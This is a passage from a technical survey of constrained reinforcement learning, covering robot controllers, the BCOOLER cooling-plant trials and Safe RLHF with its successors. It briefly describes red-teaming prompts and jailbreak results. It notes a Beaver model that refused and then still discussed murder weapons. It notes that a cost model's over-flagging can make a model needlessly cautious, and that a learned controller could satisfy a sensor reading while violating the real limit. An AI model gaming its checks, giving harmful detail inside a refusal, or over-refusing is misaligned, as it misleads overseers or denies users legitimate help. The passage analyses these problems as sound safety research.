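Each of these methods constrains an average over simulated robots, but the real robot is a single machine. Suppose that training covers ten equally likely variants of friction and motor strength, and that a policy breaks a limit in 1 percent of steps on nine of them and in 16 percent on the tenth. The average is 2.5 percent, which we can suppose is exactly the rate the designer allows. If the real robot resembles the tenth variant, it breaks the limit more than six times as often as allowed. Domain randomization makes the policy more robust, but the constraint still applies to the average rather than the worst case, and the real robot may not resemble any of the ten variants.

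The policy on the robot may also differ from the one trained under the limits. Kim and colleagues first train a "teacher" network using information available only in simulation, such as ground friction. A "student" network then learns to imitate the teacher from sensor readings, and its training includes no costs. Any guarantee for the teacher would not automatically cover the student, so the 25 minutes of measurements are better evidence about the deployed controller than the simulated results.

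Kim and colleagues note that training a policy in simulation and then transferring it to the real robot also avoids the problem of safe exploration. This approach isn't available for a plant that nobody can simulate accurately.

### Learning on a running plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two cooling plants, one at a university and one serving a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Google and DeepMind ran the trials with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. Every five minutes their controller, BCOOLER, chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, to minimise energy use. It had no simulator and was retrained daily on the plant's own data.

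BCOOLER has no Lagrange multiplier and no cost limit on average. Luo and colleagues considered penalties, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values for violations from the people who ran the buildings. Instead, the controller handles 59 limits on its own settings and 24 limits on later sensor readings at every decision:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that respect all 59 limits on settings.
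2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor will reach in the next 15 minutes.
3. It discards every combination for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation across the networks exceeds a sensor limit.
4. It usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a surcharge where the networks disagree. In 5 percent of decisions it tries a promising but uncertain one.

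Suppose water must stay below 45°F. If the networks predict 44.5°F on average, the combination passes with a spread of 0.3°F but fails with a spread of 0.8°F. The spread is only a rough safeguard, since ten networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same direction.

The old control system remained in place beneath BCOOLER. The building management system checked each recommendation and could change it before it reached the equipment. If BCOOLER found no allowed combination, or broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, control went back to the old rules. Operators could also switch BCOOLER off at any time. Human-written rules decided how many chillers should run, because a chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

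For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the old controller ran on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER saved about 9 percent of the energy at the university and 13 percent at the other site. Trane had tuned the old controller's rules beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an average plant. BCOOLER always obeys the limits on settings, but it may break the limits on sensor readings if its predictions are wrong. In the trials it kept within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

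The predictions were sometimes wrong. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so its records contained little variety, and the predictions of networks trained on them depended on the weather and the load but not on the settings. Such a network makes the same prediction for safe and unsafe settings, so step 3 would keep every combination or discard every one. The team tested whether the networks' predictions changed with each setting as engineers expected, gave the networks fewer inputs, and eventually trained them only on BCOOLER's own data.

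Writing down the limits was also difficult. Building managers could recognize a violation, but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left no allowed settings, and some forbade things that the old controller did routinely. BCOOLER also learned that a chiller's thermometer read 2°F too high, and set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F at the main sensor. This was harmless because the limit applied to the main sensor. If the main sensor had been wrong, the same skill would have let the water temperature violate the limit while the reading stayed within it.

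These are also the only trials that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts as reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and it calls them two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER's core algorithm resembles the one Google used earlier in its data centres. The survey does not count the data-centre system without a public primary source showing that it was reinforcement learning and not predictive control. BCOOLER is itself close to predictive control, since it predicts 15 minutes ahead and searches for the best action.

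### Correcting an action before it runs

Step 3 is a simple safety filter, a check that sits between the policy and the machine and blocks or changes unsafe actions. The general form leaves the policy's action $a_\pi$ alone if it is safe and otherwise executes the nearest safe one:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}\|a'-a_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(s,a')\in\mathcal{S}.$$

Here $f$ predicts the next state, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states from which the machine can still avoid harm, whatever actions the policy later outputs. If $f$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are right and the machine starts inside $\mathcal{S}$, it never leaves. This almost-sure constraint holds at every step, both during and after learning. Chane-Sane and colleagues mention earlier work of this kind, in which a "shield" replaces unsafe actions or a separate recovery policy takes over.

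The guarantee depends on the model. Suppose a robot 1 metre from a wall chooses its speed every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed $v$ it travels $0.1v$ before the next decision and needs $v^2/4$ to stop, so the filter allows at most 1.81 metres per second, even if the policy selects 2. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1.5, it travels 1.27 metres before stopping from that speed and hits the wall. A designer who knows that braking never falls below 1.5 can use that value in the filter, which then allows about 1.59 metres per second. The model can therefore be inexact, but its error must have a bound that holds in reality. A filter that relies on a learned predictor without such a bound, as BCOOLER does for its sensor limits, has no guarantee.

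A controller needs hardly any model to enforce limits on values it chooses itself. BCOOLER could therefore guarantee the 59 limits on its own settings, and a legged robot can likewise guarantee limits on its motor commands. Limits on the consequences of those commands, such as the force when a foot lands, are harder to enforce. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) notes that a simulator can impose maximum torque directly but can't do the same for ground reaction forces, and uses CaT-style terminations for such limits.

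A safety filter for a walking robot would need a bound on how the ground will respond before each foot touches it. On gravel, stairs or a pile of leaves, a filter using a bound that is certain to hold may reject nearly every step. The filter also needs a safe action to fall back on. The cooling plants could return to the rules that had controlled them for years, but a robot halfway up a staircase has no such fallback.

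## Safe RLHF, which gave a language model a cost signal

Anyone who wants to train a language model under a cost limit must first build the cost signal, because no file lists harmful sentences the way a robot's description file lists its torque limits. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University built one by training a second model on people's judgements of harm. To their knowledge, this was the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with training from human feedback. Their models gave far fewer harmful answers than the model they started from, but the program enforced a much weaker limit than the one the paper sets out to impose.

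### Ordinary RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people say which of two they prefer. A reward model then learns to give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(y,x)$ that predicts these choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that

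$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\bigl(R(y_1,x)-R(y_2,x)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When one response scores 2 points higher than another, people prefer it about 88 percent of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of zero has no meaning.

Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO, trains the language model to produce responses with higher scores. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model keeps the trained model from producing strange text that scores well.

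One score has to cover everything people care about. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who must pick one response has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

### A cost model with a zero line

In Safe RLHF, an annotator first labels each response safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The annotator then ranks two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A contractor tested about 200 candidate annotators and kept 70.

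The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model $C(y,x)$. For each pair, let $y_w$ be the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The cost model minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\bigr).$$

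The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero.

The cost therefore has a scale, which the reward lacks. A cost of 2 means an estimated 88 percent chance that the response is unsafe, a cost of 0 means 50 percent, and a cost of $-3$ means about 5 percent. A designer needs this zero line to set a cost limit in advance.

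The ranking terms also matter. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, the language model's harmlessness improved much less. This is likely because the classifier's output gives little information about which of two unsafe responses is worse, which the model needs to know to move from the worse one towards the better one.

### One constrained choice per prompt

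Formally, a language model that writes a response is an agent in a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment simply appends it. In Safe RLHF the cost is zero at every token except the last, where it equals $C(y,x)$ for the whole response. The total cost of an episode is therefore just that one score, and its expectation is

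$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\sum_x \mathcal D(x)\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,C(y,x),$$

where $\mathcal D(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in the training mix. Nothing the model writes affects which prompt comes next. The sequential problem has collapsed into one choice of response per prompt, with a single cost limit shared by all prompts.

This is close to the one-state example with fast and slow actions. Expected cost is linear in the probabilities $\pi(y|x)$, and the error that CPO's bound allows for does not arise at the level of whole responses. PPO still works token by token, because it has to determine which tokens contributed to the final score, but the constraint doesn't depend on this.

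The reduction assigns one number to a whole response, even one that gives dangerous details and then condemns them. Dai and colleagues found a version of this problem when they attacked their own first-round model. Asked about murder weapons, it refused, discussed which weapons would suit which situation, and refused again. Their method also covers only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, an answer influences what the user asks next, so harm can build up over several turns and the problem becomes sequential again.

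### From every response to the average

The paper first writes down the problem that most people would want to solve (its equation 9):

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y,x)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0\ \text{ for all } x\sim\mathcal D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x).$$

This is an almost-sure constraint, which no response may break. Dai and colleagues note that guaranteeing this is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. Taken literally, it is impossible for the models they trained. These models give every token a non-zero probability, and the training runs sampled from all tokens, so any harmful answer to a prompt has some chance of being produced.

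So they replace the constraint with an average (equation 10):

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y,x)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(y,x)\bigr]+d\le 0.$$

The designer chooses $d$, and the cost limit is $-d$. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and $-3$ in the second and third. The paper describes $d$ as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but a limit on the average cost controls that probability only loosely.

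Suppose that 90 of 100 responses have a cost of $-5$ and the other 10 have a cost of $+10$. The average is

$$\frac{90\times(-5)+10\times 10}{100}=-3.5,$$

which is within the limit of $-3$, although a tenth of the responses are harmful. The cost model itself is nearly certain that those ten are unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation", and later work has proposed several repairs.

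The limit allows more harmful responses when the safe responses have lower costs. If safe responses have a cost of $-5$, up to 13 percent of responses may have a cost of $+10$, or up to 40 percent may be just above zero. If training makes the safe responses sound even more harmless and lowers their cost to $-8$, the share allowed at $+10$ rises to 28 percent.

The optimal policy is also most likely to give harmful answers on the prompts where those answers seem most useful. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.5, moving from a refusal with a cost of $-5$ to a full answer with a cost of $+10$ lowers the combined objective by $0.5\times15=7.5$ points. Ignoring the KL penalty, the full answer therefore scores higher than the refusal whenever the reward model rates it more than 7.5 points more helpful.

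The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Questions about recipes have very low costs, which allows higher costs on questions about weapons without the average exceeding the limit. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix at the start of each round and retrained the cost model on new data, so the limit of $-3$ did not mean exactly the same thing in rounds two and three.

### The multiplier in log form

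Safe RLHF enforces the average with a Lagrangian method. PPO improves the language model, and the program updates the multiplier by

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\bigl(\bar C_k+d\bigr),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent cost-model scores. This is gradient ascent on the usual term $\lambda(\bar C+d)$, with the logarithm of $\lambda$ as the variable. It keeps the multiplier positive without the cut-off at zero in the ordinary update.

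In the example with ten harmful responses in 100, the average cost is 0.5 below the limit. With $\alpha=0.04$ and $\lambda=1$, the multiplier falls to about 0.98. The algorithm penalizes harm less because the constraint, as written, has slack.

The log form also changes how fast the multiplier moves. For small steps, the change in $\lambda$ is roughly $\alpha\lambda^2(\bar C+d)$. An overshoot of 2 raises a multiplier of 1 by 0.083 but raises a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.0008, so the method reacts slowly after a long period with cost below the limit. A large multiplier can grow very quickly. If the cost stayed 2 above the limit, a multiplier starting at 1 would reach about 4 after 10 updates and more than 8,000 after 15, while the ordinary update with the same rate would reach 2.2 after 15. In a real run the cost should fall as the multiplier rises, but the formula doesn't cap the multiplier.

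Two further details affect what the multiplier does. First, the program divides the policy's training signal by $1+\lambda$, so it effectively maximizes

$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}$$

minus a KL penalty whose weight doesn't depend on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, helpfulness and harm count equally, and at $\lambda=4$, harm has 80 percent of the weight. Secondly, the KL penalty does the job of the entropy bonus in the one-state example, so the ideal response distribution shifts smoothly as the multiplier changes. Whether the training then converges is a question for proofs, which Dai and colleagues do not offer.

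The settings varied between rounds, as did the quality of the cost model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost model picks the more harmful of two responses | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model agrees with the safe/unsafe label | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

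In the later rounds, the cost model gave about one response in seven a cost with the wrong sign. The researchers had begun adding prompts designed to trick the language model, which may have made responses harder to classify.

### The people who carried it over

Largely the same people worked on constrained reinforcement learning for simulated robots and then for language models. *OmniSafe*, a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, appeared in May 2023 with ten authors. *Safe RLHF* has eight, five of whom also appear on *OmniSafe* under the same names: Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun, Jiaming Ji, Mickel Liu and Yaodong Yang. A sixth, Josef Dai, the first author of *Safe RLHF*, gives the same e-mail address as *OmniSafe*'s Juntao Dai. The benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* shares all six except Liu. Yang is the corresponding author of both robot papers.

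The algorithm also passed from Safety Gym to language models. OmniSafe's list of methods includes PPO-Lagrangian, credited to Ray and colleagues' work on Safety Gym, and the Peking group's later dataset paper, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), calls the method that trains its language models PPO-Lagrange. OmniSafe also implements CPO and PCPO, which come with a bound on each update, but the group chose the simple multiplier method, which had kept closest to the cost limits in Safety Gym. By October 2023, the introduction to Ji and colleagues' *Safety-Gymnasium* cited reducing toxic output from language models as a use of constrained reinforcement learning.

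### What three rounds of training achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA, and trained it in three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Before the second and third rounds, the team tested the current model with prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. For instance, they asked it to play a bigoted character or to explain the advantages of something harmful. They added the prompts that succeeded to the training data.

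On the researchers' own evaluation set, annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. The set combines prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, and a tenth of the attack prompts from each round. Its prompts are therefore much more provocative than those in everyday use, and some closely resemble the training prompts.

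The models also became more helpful. Human judges rated Beaver-v3 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points for harmlessness, gaps that correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

These improvements are large, but they can't be credited to any one change, because the prompts, human labels, cost model, limit and settings all changed between rounds. The paper's smaller experiments, all based on the first round, give some idea of what each part contributed.

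When annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with each other on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons. When they gave one overall preference for the same responses, they agreed on 61.7 percent. The researchers also spot-checked the annotators' work, and their approval rate was at least 90 percent with the separate questions but below 80 percent with the single question. This is good evidence that the separate questions are easier to answer consistently, although agreement of about two-thirds is still modest, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time.

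Ordinary RLHF trained on the single preference improved helpfulness notably, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. That run also lacked a cost model and a multiplier, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the labels.

To test the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a fixed penalty on cost, which they call reward shaping, and tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. This comparison is cleaner because both methods used the same reward and cost models. Harmlessness suffered at low weights and helpfulness at high weights. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did, according to GPT-4.

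The theory doesn't predict the adaptive method's advantage over reward shaping. With a KL penalty, each weight has a single best policy, so the constrained optimum is also the optimum for one fixed weight, the final multiplier. With that weight, the same KL penalty and enough training, reward shaping should do as well. The adaptive method may have found a weight that the seven trials missed, for example between 2 and 5, or the changing weight may have helped during a short training run. The two methods may also have differed in more than the multiplier. The fixed-penalty formula in the paper, $R-\nu C$, does not divide by $1+\nu$. If those runs kept the standard KL coefficient, then at a weight of 100 the KL penalty was about fifty times weaker, relative to the rest of the objective, than in Safe RLHF. This could explain some of the damage at high weights.

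Even so, the multiplier has a practical advantage, since the search over weights took seven training runs and didn't find a better model. Dai and colleagues contrast the multiplier with systems such as Llama 2, whose developers set the balance between separate scores by hand.

**Constraint satisfaction.** The paper gives the least evidence on whether the models met the cost limit. It plots the multiplier and the moving average of cost for the first round, when the limit was 0. For the later rounds, it reports harm rates and Elo scores, but the limit of $-3$ applies to average cost. A model with 2.45 percent harmful responses could have an average cost above or below $-3$.

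The final model's costs were also measured under different conditions from its training costs. During training, the model sampled responses at a temperature of 1.2, which adds randomness. The scatter plots that show costs moving to the safe side use greedy search, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Meeting the cost limit with sampled responses doesn't guarantee meeting it with greedy ones, though the greedy ones are plausibly safer.

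So the researchers needed annotators to measure the 2.45 percent, because the method gave them no way to infer it from the limit.

### Objections to the cost model

Other groups have mostly kept the framework and changed parts of it. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as limiting expected cost with a primal-dual version of PPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains its own reward and cost models on the Peking group's preference data and replaces the limit on expected cost with a probabilistic constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

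Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the ranking term in the cost model's loss is a structural flaw. When annotators compare two harmless responses, the loss raises the predicted cost of the slightly worse one, possibly above zero, which would mark it as harmful. With $k$ responses to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so they conclude that the rankings outweigh the labels as $k$ grows.

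That argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes a label term for each of the two responses in every comparison. Suppose five safe responses all start at a cost of zero. The most harmful one appears in four comparisons, and each ranking term pushes its cost up. If its safe label counted only once, the upward push would start out four times as strong as the downward push. In the published loss the label counts four times, so the two pushes are equal at first, and the downward push becomes stronger as the costs of the other four responses fall below zero. With consistent annotations and a model free to set each score, no safe response ends up with a cost above zero. Real annotations are inconsistent, however, and a network can't set each score freely, so the objection may still hold in practice.

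Pandit and colleagues report more troubling results. They ran two cost models on 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF's language model and had people check the responses each one passed as safe. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94, of which 86 were safe. Their own model, a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples, passed 786, of which 714 were safe. They conclude that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. On XSTest, whose 450 prompts mix harmful questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the cost model scored 0.07 on Safe RLHF's responses, compared with 0.89 for human judges.

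These results are hard to reconcile with the 86 percent accuracy in the original paper. Either the cost model generalizes very badly to data unlike its own, or the two groups scored it differently. If it does flag harmless text this often, the inflated costs would raise the multiplier during training and make the language model too cautious, reducing its helpfulness rather than its safety.

On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, Safe RLHF's model gave 98 unsafe responses and Pandit and colleagues' model gave 14. Pandit and colleagues judged safety with their own cost model, which favours the system trained on it. The difference was smaller when people compared responses to 1,172 prompts. They found Pandit and colleagues' model less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, with 40 ties. Still, 98 in 120 is so far above 2.45 percent that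 the prompts must account for much of the gap. A limit on average cost applies to the mix of prompts used in training, and an attacker picks prompts from outside it.

To fix this, Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed weight on any cost above the limit, as Lee and colleagues did for walking robots. They prove that an optimal policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the weight is large enough, but they train with a moderate weight chosen by experiment. As they acknowledge, the constraint still limits only the average cost, so the example with ten harmful responses in 100 would also satisfy it.

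The original cost model is now also used to evaluate other models. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) scores its models with the Peking group's reward and cost models, and uses the original instructions for the AI judge with GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4. It reverses the sign of the cost, so a cost of $-4.71$ becomes a harmlessness score of 4.71, where higher is better. This drops the idea behind a cost limit, that a response can be safe enough. It also allows responses of up to 2,048 tokens, whereas Dai and colleagues set a maximum length of 512 when they trained the cost models for their three rounds. If the cost model used for scoring was trained with the same maximum, it may be scoring text much longer than any it was trained on.

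### Safe RLHF-V

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes several members of the original team, extended the method to models that take images as well as text. Like the original paper, it begins by requiring every response to have a cost of at most zero, but then constrains the average cost in training.

Ji and colleagues report that naive updates to the multiplier $\lambda$ could make the model collapse, so they added a ceiling on $\lambda$, which they call a budget bound. The main text gives the ordinary update with this ceiling, and the appendix repeats the log form from 2023. They do not identify the cause of the collapses, but it may be the log form's tendency to accelerate when the cost stays above the limit.

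In the training curves, the untrained model exceeded the cost limit, so the multiplier rose quickly to its ceiling and stayed there while the cost came down. It then oscillated along with the reward and the cost, and fell to zero as the curves settled. In theory, a multiplier of zero at the optimum means that the limit isn't restricting the reward, which would be surprising if helpfulness and safety conflict. The run may have ended before the growing reward pushed the cost up to the limit again.

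A ceiling also restricts how far the multiplier can adjust to enforce the limit. Once the multiplier reaches the ceiling, the method applies a fixed penalty, and whether the limit holds depends on whether the designer set the ceiling high enough.

The paper offers better evidence for adapting the multiplier than the 2023 comparison does. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B from several starting values of the multiplier, once with the value fixed and once with updates. When the multiplier was fixed, helpfulness and safety depended strongly on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With updates, the win rates for both against the original model ended near 70 percent regardless of the starting value. A designer still has to choose the multiplier's ceiling and step size.

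They also measured how much data a cost model needs. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model picked the preferred response 82.2 percent of the time, while the cost model's accuracy was 54.5 percent, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 comparisons, the accuracies were 86.3 and 80.4 percent, and the cost model put 89.7 percent of responses on the correct side of zero. Judging harm in a picture with a caption is evidently harder to learn than judging helpfulness. A team with little data could therefore have a good reward model and a nearly useless constraint, and a stable multiplier would not reveal the problem.

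Ji and colleagues report overall gains of 34.2 percent in safety and 34.3 percent in helpfulness, with GPT-4o as the judge. Safe RLHF-V beat the original model on both measures in all 15 combinations of three base models and five benchmarks. On the group's own benchmark, training LLaVA-1.5-7B with PPO for safety alone made it safer than Safe RLHF-V did. The PPO version won 95.7 percent of safety comparisons with the original model, and the Safe RLHF-V version won 57.9 percent. The Safe RLHF-V version gave up that extra safety for helpfulness, as the method is designed to do once the average cost is under the limit.

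## Convergence proofs for constrained language-model training

Several groups have kept Safe RLHF's limit on average cost and tried to prove that training meets it. They have an advantage over robotics researchers because they can write the best policy for any Lagrange multiplier as a formula. This is possible because a language model chooses one response per prompt and RLHF already penalizes drift from a reference model.

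### The best policy as a formula

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, which can follow instructions but has had no safety training, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the policy that maximizes average reward minus $\lambda$ times average cost, minus the KL penalty, is

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

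Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ starts with its probability under the reference model. The exponential raises that probability if the response is helpful and lowers it if the response is costly, and $Z_\lambda(x)$ rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the reweighting.

Suppose that a user asks a dangerous question and that the reference model gives a full answer 80 percent of the time and refuses 20 percent of the time. The full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of $-2$. With $\beta=1$ and a cost limit of 0, different multipliers give these policies:

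| Multiplier | Share of full answers | Average cost | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.847 | 50% | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 35% | −0.60 | 1.82 |
| 1.5 | 7% | −1.73 | 2.46 |

Training for reward alone makes the model more dangerous than it was before training. The right multiplier is 0.847, where the average cost equals the limit. The dual function $D(\lambda)$ in the last column, which is the best value of the combined objective at each multiplier, is also lowest there.

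Because the best policy is a formula, so is the dual function. With a cost limit $d$, it is

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The inner average is over responses from the reference model, which already exists. The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is the limit minus the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$, so $D$ falls while the policy's average cost is above the limit and rises once it is below. The second derivative of $D$ is the variance of the cost under $\pi_\lambda$, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. This is never negative, so finding the multiplier is a convex problem in one variable, however large the language model is.

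The KL penalty also smooths the kink in the dual function from the example with fast and slow actions, so the optimal multiplier determines a single policy.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this into a two-stage method in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. First, the reference model writes many responses, a reward model and a safety model score them, and an ordinary optimizer finds the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D$. The researchers then train the language model once, on the reward plus the safety score weighted by that fixed $\lambda$. Safe RLHF has to keep updating the language model to learn how its cost changes with the multiplier, whereas this method can test many multipliers on the same stored scores.

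The search provably converges quickly if some policy meets every limit with room to spare and no combination of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone. Near the optimum, each step reduces the remaining error by at least a fixed factor.

Their constraint differs from Safe RLHF's in one respect. It requires the trained model to beat the reference model's average safety score by a margin $b$, so it needs only differences between scores, and a safety model whose scores are all shifted by some amount on a given prompt works equally well. The designer gives up the zero line that Dai and colleagues built into their cost model. A margin of 5 guarantees an improvement of 5 over the starting point, which may still be a dangerous model if the starting point was bad enough. (With a known average for the reference model, one can convert a margin into an absolute limit.)

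Another theorem covers errors in the reward and safety models. If the models are accurate to within some average error, measured on the reference model's responses, the trained policy misses the true limit by an amount proportional to the safety model's error. A small average error does not ensure accuracy on the trained policy's responses, because training makes some rare responses common. Huang and colleagues ran many of their tests with $\beta=0.1$. At that value, a combined score 0.7 higher than the alternatives multiplies a response's odds by about 1,100, so a response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 tries would make up about a tenth of the ideal policy's output. A mistake in its safety score would hardly change the average error under the reference model.

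The search for the multiplier can also miss such responses. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, so a response with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear for only about one prompt in 80.

### DPO and the test on a 7B model

For the second stage, Huang and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning and used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model directly on pairs of responses. It runs the closed form backwards. With $\lambda=0$, solving the formula for the reward gives

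$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for that reward. The Bradley-Terry model of human choices uses only differences between rewards, so $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute for a language model, cancels. DPO then adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible:

$$\min_\pi\;-\sum\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

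with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. The language model serves as its own reward model, and training resembles fitting a classifier.

Huang and colleagues trained on a combined score by relabelling pairs of responses. A simulated judge chose between the two responses in each pair, with probabilities set by the reward plus $\lambda$ times the safety score. If there are enough pairs and the model can represent every policy, DPO on these labels gives the constrained optimum. No real network can represent every policy, so experiments are needed to test whether the theory carries over.

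They tested it on the Peking group's reproduction of Alpaca-7B, the model that Safe RLHF started from, and scored responses with that group's first reward and cost models. They set eight safety margins from $-1.4$ to 5.4, where a negative margin lets the model become less safe than the reference. For each margin, they computed a multiplier from the stored scores, predicted the safety gain, trained a model and measured the gain on new responses. The predictions were close to the measurements, and the trained models nearly met their margins.

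This is better evidence of constraint satisfaction than Safe RLHF offers, because it compares a stated limit with a measured average on the final model. It also suggests that the limited flexibility of a 7-billion-parameter network matters little here. However, the same cost model was used for both training and measurement, so the experiment shows that training reached a limit on the learned cost but would not reveal the cost model's mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo, the separate judge, compared responses in pairs. Those comparisons could confirm that models trained with larger multipliers were safer and less helpful, but not that any of them met a limit.

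A second version of the method works without reward or cost models. It trains one model with DPO for helpfulness and another for safety, and scores each response by the change in its log-probability. Huang and colleagues left this version out of their test of constraint satisfaction because it has no cost model to measure safety with.

### Constrained DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, which appeared a few months earlier, uses the same closed form but finds the multiplier by repeated training. Its method, C-DPO, picks a multiplier, relabels the preference data by $r-\lambda c$, runs DPO, measures the average cost of the resulting model and moves the multiplier in the usual direction. The proof that this works assumes each DPO run finds the exact optimum. Every new multiplier requires a full training run, which Huang and colleagues avoid by using stored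 scores.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, with five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. The averages below are for a cost limit of 0 and use the Peking group's scoring method.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| C-DPO, multiplier 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
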